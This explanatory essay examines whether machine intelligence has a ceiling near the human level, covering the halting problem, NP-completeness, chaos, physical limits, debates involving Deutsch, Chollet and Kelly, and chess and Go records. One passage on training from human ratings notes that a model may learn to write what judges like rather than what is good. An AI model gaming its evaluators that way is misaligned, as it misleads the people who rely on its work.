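1. List every possible position, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player in checkmate.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
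3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until they add no new marks. The remaining positions are draws.

Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. The full game has more than 10^44 positions, so a machine that checked a trillion trillion of them every second would need over three trillion years to check them all. Nobody knows whether perfect play from the starting position leads to a win or a draw. Even the programs that beat Magnus Carlsen may be far from perfect play.

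In chess, even perfect play can't save a lost position. A player with only a king will lose to any competent amateur who has a king and a queen. The best result that player can get is a loss, so a stronger player would do no better than the weakest one.

### Problems that computers can't solve

Some problems have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, deciding whether any given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program called Checker could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs Checker on its own code and does the opposite of what Checker predicts. Checker would be wrong about that program.

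This limit leaves endless room for improvement. Suppose a version of Checker is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. It will never give one about its contrary program, which will therefore wait forever. The programmer now knows that this program never finishes and can add that fact to Checker. The new version settles one more case, but it has its own contrary program, so the programmer can keep repeating the process without ever settling every case.

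Other problems have a method that works but takes too long. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. It belongs to a large family of problems whose yes-or-no versions are called NP-complete. Every known exact method for these problems becomes impossibly slow on the hardest large cases. Most computer scientists believe that no method exists whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This conjecture, called P ≠ NP, is unproven.

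If each extra city doubles the time needed, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more cities in the same time, and a machine a million times faster only 20 more.

McDermott used the conjecture that P ≠ NP against Chalmers, whose argument for an intelligence explosion requires people to create AI by a method they can extend. McDermott took this to mean that each improved program must quickly solve every problem of some larger size in an NP-complete family. If P ≠ NP, no method can keep producing such programs. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion only requires programs that improve themselves until they vastly outperform people. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed with the reply.

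The reply is convincing because people don't solve these problems exactly either. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson, who observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, and that machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Good approximations are also often easy to find. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest one, while the largest case that *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities.

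For some problems, though, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network, even a rough approximation is hard. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a group anywhere near the largest in every network. Nobody knows whether designing better AI systems is more like planning a route or finding that group. McDermott also doubted that existing methods could be extended far enough, and the reply doesn't settle that. Chalmers answers that his argument needs only a small extension to get from human-level AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods after that.

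Naam argues that difficulty can prevent an intelligence explosion even if it doesn't grow exponentially. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, an AI of intelligence 2 can do two units in the time a mind of intelligence 1 needs for one. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence 1.4, only 70 percent of the AI's own. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam holds resources fixed. Under the same rule, the AI could design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself by working 2.4 times as long. Each later generation would take 10 percent longer than the one before, so intelligence would grow without bound, but by the same amount every year rather than explosively.

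Approximations are useless when only the exact answer counts, as with a secret key. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, a common length. But spies rarely have to search for a key this way. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden that show the US National Security Agency stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and exploiting software bugs. A limit on solving one problem does little to restrain an agent that can reach its goal by solving a different one.

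### Prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the length of a useful forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error:

Forecast range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, and the starting error is a hundredth of the largest tolerable one. The forecast is then useful for about 10 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate allow ten more doublings, which extends the range by 15 days, to 25. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to 40.

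More precise measurements may help even less than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first halving of the error adds 1.5 days and each later halving adds 20 percent less than the previous one, even infinitely many halvings would add only 7.5 days in total.

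Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. An error grows as follows:

1. The ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of its expected path. It hits the disc at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least d/R (in radians).
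2. The ball bounces off at twice that angle from its expected direction.
3. By the time it reaches the next disc, it is at least 2L/R × d from its expected path, which is five times the original error.

After 12 bounces, an atom-sized error in the ball's starting position has grown to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc. Nobody can do much better by measuring that position more precisely, because quantum mechanics would then make the ball's velocity less certain.

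This example shows a limit on prediction and lets us compare people with that limit. If someone can locate the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the prediction error exceeds the radius on the fifth bounce. Instruments 100,000 times as precise would extend the prediction by only seven bounces, however intelligent the machine using them.

The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is much less certain. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the usual figure of two weeks to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days, and argues that longer forecasts are not impossible. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports that a study involving Penn State researchers confirmed the figure of about two weeks. Forecasts were already reliable for nine or ten days, so that limit left only four or five more days to gain.

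AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used Google's GraphCast to forecast past weather, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the model's errors. With the best starting conditions, the forecasts had some skill for at least 33 days. But finding those conditions required knowing how the weather had turned out, so forecasters couldn't use this method to predict next month's weather. Voosen's *30-day forecast?* (2025) notes that the researchers tested the method only on historical data, and that experts urge caution.

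The adjusted conditions also helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, but by less. This suggests that the adjustments partly corrected real errors in the measurements and partly compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines another worry, that tiny errors might grow too slowly in AI models, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

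Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports that Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth think the limit could be around 129 days, much longer than the two-week estimate. Forecasters have already come most of the way to a two-week limit, but less than a tenth of the way to a 129-day one.

### Getting round chaos

A reasoner that can't predict the details of a chaotic system may still predict its averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They also say nobody has settled how much chaos in single neurons affects the brain as a whole.

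An agent can also avoid the chaos. Expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so they rarely need to predict more than one shot. AI Impacts notes that a machine could beat people this way, or by reacting faster. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* argues that the more an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs long-range forecasts. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it would fall, but can keep it upright for minutes by correcting each small tilt.

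Control is also limited, because it requires frequent corrections and enough force, and the atmosphere is harder to move than a broom. The low limit on prediction therefore restricts agents much more in some tasks than in others.

### Noise and missing facts

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and each toss is independent. The best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who guesses heads on a random 70 percent of tosses and tails on the rest will be right only 58 percent of the time. That person can gain 12 percentage points by reasoning better, but no reasoner, however intelligent, can use the record of past tosses to exceed 70 percent.

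The lowest possible error depends on what the reasoner can observe. A reasoner with footage of a coin leaving the hand might predict many of the tosses, because some of what looked like noise was missing information. Better instruments can therefore lower the minimum error, which better reasoning from the same observations can't do.

More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. If a set of scales has a random error of about one gram, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about a tenth of a gram. Reducing it to a hundredth of a gram takes 10,000 readings. When the errors follow a bell curve, no other way of analysing the readings is reliably more accurate than averaging them.

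Some facts can't be worked out from existing data. If two theories agree about every observation so far, any reasoner needs a new observation to tell them apart, including AIXI, the highest-scoring agent on Legg and Hutter's measure. The twenty-questions limit also sets a minimum on how many answers any learner needs. People have probably come closer to learning all they can from existing data in some fields than in others. A scientist has room to improve without a new experiment only if the old data contain a pattern they have overlooked.

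### Physics

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If an arithmetic operation erases about 1,000 bits, it needs at least 3 × 10^−18 joules. Hutter cites estimates that the brain, which uses about 20 watts, does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. The table compares the brain with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that does about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts.

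| | Joules per operation | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2 × 10^−15 to 2 × 10^−14 | about 700 to 7,000 |
| H100 chip | 7 × 10^−13 | about 240,000 |

These figures are rough because nobody knows exactly what counts as an operation in a brain. They suggest that brains are closer to the limit than chips are, but both are far from it. The limit is also lower at lower temperatures, and it doesn't apply to computations that erase nothing. A large data centre can make up for its chips' inefficiency by using millions of times as much power as a brain.

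No signal can travel faster than light. Nerve signals travel at roughly 1 to 100 metres a second, so light is between 3 million and 300 million times as fast. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than ours. Fitting five years into a second is a speed-up of about 160 million. That is in the upper half of the range, so a machine laid out like a brain would probably have to be smaller than a brain to reach that speed.

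The speed of light also limits how fast the parts of a large machine can communicate. Light takes 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, and a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes 85 million cycles in that time. The parts of a planet-sized computer would therefore have to work mostly on their own.

Growth through expansion into space would also eventually slow. If machines spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so their resources can't keep growing exponentially. After 100 years the volume is growing by about 3 percent a year, and after 1,000 years by about 0.3 percent.

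Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would reasonably approximate a singularity, even though physics probably rules out a true one.

### Ord's list of ceilings

Machines may stop improving long before they reach any of these limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six levels at which growth could end:

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
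|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments, can lose unbalanced games and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
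| Training data | The data lack much information that depends on context or is hard to put into words |
| Earlier limits | The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that its successors never overcome |

Growth stops at the lowest limit that the machines can't raise. A system that reached the limits of silicon might invent another kind of chip, and one that lacked data might run experiments, but no invention can raise the limit on intelligence itself.

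Ord warns that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the top of this list, and then model the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. If growth can stop lower down, two explosions that start from different systems might end at different levels. He adds that a system could become too large or complicated to improve before it came close to optimal in any respect.

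### Whether a ceiling exists and where it is

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that computability theory refutes Chalmers. An ordinary computer program can't create a system that solves problems beyond the reach of all programs, so he concluded that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously below that limit. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be equivalent to ordinary programs, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of what such programs can do.

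The argument from chaos has the same gap. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a machine can fall short of omniscience and still have ample room to surpass people. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that it would prevent one from outsmarting humanity. A machine planning a month ahead doesn't need to know next month's weather to outsmart opponents who don't know it either.

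But a distant ceiling on intelligence itself doesn't guarantee that machines can get far above people. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, though he would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation allows. To measure how far machines could surpass people at a task, we need to know how well people do and what the best possible result is. The best possible result is known for Heninger's pinball table, but not for the design of AI systems, which is the task that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

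## Arguments that human intelligence is near the ceiling

Nobody knows how good the best possible designer of AI systems would be, so arguments about how far people fall short of it are indirect. Hutter doubted that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence but could not rule it out. Other writers think that people have already reached the limit in the sense that matters, or that no machine could far surpass them.

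### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post with a long discussion underneath, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In outline, it runs:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
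2. People can add speed and memory from outside, with paper and computers.
3. So if something were permanently beyond people, the cause would have to be a difference in kind.
4. But something that people could never understand, whatever tools they had, would be inexplicable, and to believe in such things is to believe in the supernatural.
5. Therefore people can understand anything that any mind can.

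Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

The first two premises are plausible, but they leave out time. *Slowly booting full Linux on the intel 4004 for fun, art* describes running a modern operating system on a chip from 1971. The Intel 4004 has 2,300 transistors, handles four bits at a time and has no instructions for basic logical operations such as AND and OR. The programmer Dmitry Grinberg attached extra memory and wrote a program that makes the chip imitate a more advanced processor. The chip's own registers and stack hold only 112 bits, so nearly everything sits in the added memory, much as someone doing long division keeps most of the work on paper.

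Linux ran on the Intel 4004, but starting it took 4.76 days and listing the files in a folder took 16 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU*. If a laptop starts in 20 seconds, the 4004 is about 20,000 times slower, and a job that takes the laptop a month would take the 4004 about 1,700 years. With enough memory, the two can run the same programs, but nobody would call them equally capable.

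People are in a similar position when they compute by hand. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32 million years to do what an H100 chip does in one second.

Deutsch accepts that speed matters. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says there are travelling salesman problems that people could not solve within the age of the universe. He answers that people could use the technology behind any faster thinker to speed up their own thinking. His claim is therefore only that a person with such additions could reach the ceiling, and a person without them may be far below it.

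It is also unclear who does the understanding when a person works with pencil and paper. One commenter on the forum post argues that the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together. He compares this to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the questions. Another commenter says that with unlimited paper and time he could probably calculate a gigantic number, but that this has little to do with understanding the result.

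The fourth premise is the weakest. A chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, yet quantum theory isn't supernatural. Deutsch would reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, are "universal explainers" and that no higher level exists, but this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. If there were ideas that no human could think of, people couldn't list them to check.

Deutsch also concedes to Patel that someone could in principle program an ape's brain with a full human intellect. If so, apes and people differ mostly in software, and both have hardware that is universal in his sense. Having universal hardware therefore doesn't show that human software is the best possible, which limits what follows from the first premise.

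Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion concerns only what people could eventually understand. A machine that could understand only what people can might still do in a week what would take them a century.

### Chollet's argument from culture

Two years before Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning, he wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes several passages from it. The argument is roughly this:

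1. What a mind can achieve depends on its body, upbringing, tools and surrounding knowledge as well as its brain.
2. Civilisation supplies most of these, and billions of people improve them slowly.
3. No single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own.
4. An AI would depend on civilisation in the same way.
5. So no AI could run far ahead on its own.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen likewise locates intelligence in bodies, tools and society.

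Chollet thinks that better brains would make little difference because the environment is what holds people back, so his argument doesn't require human brains to be the best possible. Bostrom (2009) takes almost the opposite view in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded his book of the same name. He calls human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation.

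As evidence, Chollet says that people with an IQ of 170 have no more impact in their fields than people with an IQ of 130, and that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of only 126. But tests can't measure an IQ of 170 reliably, and a few famous scientists are a poor sample. In the study of gifted children that Hsu describes, differences within the top 1 percent still predicted doctorates and patents, which is evidence against Chollet's claim.

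Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argues that differences between people reveal little about what is possible, because people are all so alike. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the separate parts. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein had much the same mental machinery as everyone else, whereas a machine could be 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than a human brain.

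Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human could.

His main example is the board game Go. Human skill at Go is cultural. Masters study a huge number of old games and grow up playing against stronger players, and no one could reinvent all that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by learning from recorded human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero used none of this inherited knowledge and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

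Yudkowsky adds that people combine their brains badly. Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four masters.

The reply leaves open how far the Go result applies to other problems. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the rest of human problem-solving, and he challenges critics to say where it lies. One possible difference is the feedback available. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and tell at once who won, so AlphaGo Zero could replace centuries of human play with millions of its own games, but nobody has a perfect simulator for medicine. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. For example, he argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without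 a collider.

AI research depends on experiments more than Go does but less than particle physics does. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while their computers stay the same, and suggests that progress might become 50 times faster. If research consisted of fixed steps, a 50-fold speedup would require thinking to take up 98 percent of the original time. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller experiments, which would help, but neither he nor Chollet measures how much of the work is thinking.

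Chollet also writes that self-improving systems tend to improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially, which is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule. But this is the growth of a whole civilisation, so it doesn't contradict the claim that no single mind can outpace the rest of its civilisation.

The culture argument has a gap because it applies only to a single machine surrounded by human institutions. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI, and the copies can pass on what they learn by sharing files, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If intelligence resides in societies, a society of machines might be more intelligent than ours.

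### Can a system trained on people surpass them?

A third argument is that a language model trained on human text can't exceed human ability, because it learns to predict what people wrote, and a perfect copy of a person would be no better than the person. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that shares Deutsch's outlook, makes the related argument that larger models recognize patterns better but don't gain the ability to create explanations.

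The second premise holds for a copy of one person, but a language model learns from millions of people. Someone who knew as much law as a lawyer, as much chemistry as a chemist and as much about bridges as an engineer would have broader knowledge than any of them, even without surpassing them in their own fields.

Pooling can also improve accuracy. Suppose 70 percent of people answer each question in a quiz correctly and the rest make different mistakes. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would score about 70 percent, while one that always gave the most common answer would score 100. Pooling fails when most people share a misconception, because the most common answer is then wrong.

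Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A person can multiply 89 by 97 and then write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that reads the line from left to right has to predict the factors from the product, which is harder than multiplying them. A scientist may spend a year on an experiment and report the result in a sentence. A model that could reliably predict such sentences would be a better scientist than the people it learned from. Training might not produce such a model, but the prediction objective still rewards ability beyond the human level.

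Developers also train models by methods other than imitation. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. It is an old example from a narrow field, but developers now reward language models for answers that a computer can check, so a model can learn a method that works even if no person ever wrote it down. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. That result is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the human level, although it doesn't show how much of the performance came from human text and how much from later training.

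The argument has more force when no computer can check the answer. Developers then usually rely on human judgment, so the limit is how well people can recognise good work, which often includes work they couldn't have produced. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts whose quality follows a bell curve. The best will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who could identify it each time could train the model to write much better. But if the judges' ratings correlate with real quality at only 0.2, the draft they choose will on average be half a standard deviation above the mean, and the model may learn to write what the judges like instead of what is good.

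In METR's 2026 tests, models did badly at designing evaluations and at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit this pattern, but poor performance now doesn't establish a permanent limit.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Kelly rejects the idea that minds can stand above or below one another at all. He argues as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities.
2. Each ability has a finite limit, as every physical quantity seems to.
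3. A designer has to trade abilities off against one another, so no mind can be the best at everything.
4. So "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and growth in AI will produce a variety of minds, none of them above all the rest.

To support the first premise, he points out that nobody can rank eight very different animals, among them a squirrel, an octopus and a parrot, on a single scale of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which few people could do, but it is very bad at most of what people do.

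Minds with many abilities can still be ranked in some cases. If a person scores 5 for memory and 8 for judgment, and a machine scores 9 and 4, their order depends on how much each ability counts. If a later machine scores 9 for both, it ranks above the person whatever the weights. Kelly expects that no machine will ever surpass people in every ability, and points out that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But an intelligence explosion requires only machines that are better at designing AI, and a machine that lacks some other abilities may still be better at that.

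The trade-offs in the third premise apply most clearly when resources are fixed. A phone's camera, calculator and map are each better than many of the separate devices people carried decades ago, because the technology improved. A specialist with the same resources might still beat a general system at any one task, but the general system could still beat people at all of them.

Kelly then asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" His first premise makes this hard to answer for intelligence as a whole, since each ability would have its own maximum. Kelly himself says that calculators exceed people at arithmetic and that Google exceeds them in memory, so people are not at the maximum for those abilities. A finite limit can also be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is about 30 million times a sprinter's speed.

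Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential growth in what AI systems can do, as opposed to the resources that go into them. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, have since grown exponentially for years. He could correctly reply that they measure one family of tasks on one scale, but his claim covered every measure.

### The first species to build a civilisation

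The case for a distant ceiling starts with the brain's physical limits. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists his reasons for confidence that machines can be much more intelligent than any biological creature. Among them are faster parts, more room, better memory and the ability to copy and edit software. Some of the differences are very large:

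| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | a neuron fires up to about 200 times a second | a chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Power | 20 watts | 100 million watts in a large data centre |
| Size | has to fit in a skull | can fill a building |
| Passing on skills | years of teaching | copying a file |

The ten-millionfold advantage in the first row doesn't necessarily mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast, because billions of neurons work at once. By the estimates Hutter cites, a brain does at least as many operations a second as an H100 chip. The roughly five-millionfold advantage in power is more straightforward, even though chips do less computing per watt than a brain does.

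These figures show that machines can have more resources than brains, and leave open how much intelligence the resources would buy. A second argument, from evolution, tries to show that people are not already close to the limit:

1. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, and civilisation appeared within that time.
2. Our less intelligent ancestors lived for millions of years without building one.
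3. So civilisation began almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as some species became intelligent enough.
4. The first species to pass a threshold is unlikely to be far above it.
5. So people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect them to be near the most intelligent species possible.

The first land animals and gliders were poor walkers and fliers compared with their descendants. By analogy, humans, as the first builders of civilisation, should be poor thinkers compared with what could follow.

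The third step is open to doubt. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old but has farmed for only about 12,000, so people with brains much like ours lived without civilisation for most of that time. They may have lacked a stable climate, large enough populations or enough accumulated knowledge. If so, they may have passed the necessary level of intelligence long before civilisation began, and by an unknown margin. This weakens the claim that people are barely intelligent enough for civilisation, but it doesn't support the claim that they are near the ceiling, because a species can be well above the minimum and still far below the maximum.

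Another reply is that evolution may have stopped where it did because the drawbacks of greater intelligence outweighed its benefits. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. If these were the limits that mattered, they don't apply to machines, since a data centre can draw more power and its size isn't constrained by birth. Evolution also never produced wheels or steel bones, as Yudkowsky notes, because it has to work through small changes that are each beneficial, a restriction engineers don't face.

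Some trade-offs might apply to any thinker, though. Chollet suggests that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and he thinks this may be related to why people with very high IQs are, by his account, more prone to certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans being much smarter than chimpanzees. He also expects that unusually clever chimpanzees would have more neurological problems, because any biological system is more likely to break down outside its normal range.

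Yudkowsky goes further and infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that each addition brought increasing benefits. The growth does suggest that the benefits of larger brains outweighed the burden of feeding them. But that burden may have eased as our ancestors found better food, in which case brains could have grown even if each addition brought less benefit than the last. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the record of brain growth. That record also ends at the human brain, so it provides little evidence about what would happen beyond it.

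### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence, and distinguishing them clarifies much of the disagreement. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that no number of people could do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't.

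*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the first two with an internet search for a fact. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. It therefore suggests that a fast mind can usually do anything a comparable group can, though a group may benefit from its members' different knowledge.

Deutsch accepts that other minds could be faster or more numerous than ours, but denies that any could be better in kind. Chollet regards civilisation as already a collective intelligence, and doubts that a fast or clever new mind could outpace it. Kelly expects new kinds of thinking, including some that people can't do, but refuses to call them higher than ours.

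How much adding more researchers would help is an open question. In the discussion under the notes, the commenter PhilGoetz reports that he counted important advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He attributes this to how science is organised, because scientists have time to read only so many papers and most work goes unnoticed. Others reply that the easy discoveries were made first. One, a physicist, says that early work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, consisted of attaching a few wires and taking measurements, and it earned a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfect sheets of different materials and then destroying the base beneath them without leaving a flaw.

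If scientists waste most of their effort because they can't keep up with one another, a million AI researchers with shared memories could avoid much of that waste. If the remaining problems are harder, the AI researchers would face the same difficulty as people. Both causes could contribute. PhilGoetz's counts are unpublished.

Quality is the hardest of the three forms of superintelligence to establish, because nobody can describe in advance an idea that no human could have. More speed doesn't automatically produce it, since a mouse's brain running a million times as fast would presumably still not learn algebra. Deutsch would agree, but say that people have already made the only jump in quality that matters. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually create the other two, so a fast machine might discover how to build a better one, if a better kind of mind is possible.

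Even if human intelligence is near the ceiling, speed alone could put machines far beyond people in what they achieve. Chalmers, for example, imagines a being that does five years of the Manhattan Project's work in a second.

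## Measured performance above the human level

Chess programs have kept improving for years since passing the world champion, which suggests that the best human play was not close to the best possible. Machines have led in chess and Go for long enough to show how much room there was above the best humans, but in other tasks they have only recently caught up or moved ahead.

### Chess and Go

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) collects Elo ratings from several sources:

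| Player | Year | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, at beginner level | 1957 | about 800 |
| Rybka 1.2, the first program rated above every human | 2006 | 2902 |
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the human record | 2014 | 2882 |
| Best program on the Swedish computer chess list | 2020 | 3558 |

On these figures, progress didn't slow at the human level. Programs gained about 43 points a year before they passed the best humans and 47 points a year in the 14 years after. The 1957 rating is a rough estimate, but an error of 200 points would change the earlier rate by only about 4 points a year.

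The size of the lead is less certain. A gap of 676 points implies that the 2020 program would score 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak. But the program's rating comes mostly from games against other programs, and Carlsen's comes from games against people, so the two ratings may not be comparable. If the Swedish list is 200 points too high relative to human ratings, the true gap is 476 points and the program would score 94 percent. Serious games between people and programs could settle this, but top players have little reason to play them.

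We can roughly judge a lead by comparing it with the differences among people. AI Impacts puts the average player at 1500, 1,382 points below Carlsen's peak. If we take the ratings at face value, the program's lead over Carlsen is about half that gap.

Draws make further progress in chess harder to measure. Most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw, so two nearly perfect programs would draw almost every game. A program that wins two games out of 100 and draws the rest has an Elo lead of only 7 points. Organisers of computer tournaments now start games from unbalanced positions, because the best programs would otherwise draw nearly all of them. This suggests that chess programs may be approaching a ceiling well above the level of the best humans.

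Handicap games avoid this problem. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when chess programs first beat the best humans, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put people ahead again. Programs can now give a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. A program can win from a lost position only if its opponent makes mistakes, so these results show that the best humans still make serious ones. But part of the programs' success may come from setting problems that people find hard, which is a different skill from playing perfectly.

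Go programs also kept improving after they passed people. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that a version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points.

People have also learned from the programs. Karlsson links a rise in the creativity of human Go players to the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that let them study how a machine evaluates moves. AI Impacts thinks the human chess record is probably higher than it would have been without computers. So the best players before these programs had apparently not reached the limit of human ability.

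### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to get from a low human level to a high one:

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | above the best human | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner | above the best human | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

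The StarCraft figure is from Korzekwa (2020), and the figure for photographs is from AI Impacts (2020). The last row covers a narrower range than the others because even an untrained person recognises most objects.

These results count against Yudkowsky's suggestion that an improving machine would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein almost at once. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* reports that his argument seemed convincing until data of this kind suggested the opposite.

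But the time machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they improve as well as on how widely people differ. If programs had gained 430 Elo points a year instead of 43, they would have crossed the same range in five years instead of 49. A wide human range also doesn't show how much room there is above it. Chess ratings from after machines passed the best humans are better evidence of that than the time the crossing took.

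### A prediction of little room above people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but think few real-world intellectual tasks are like it. They argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

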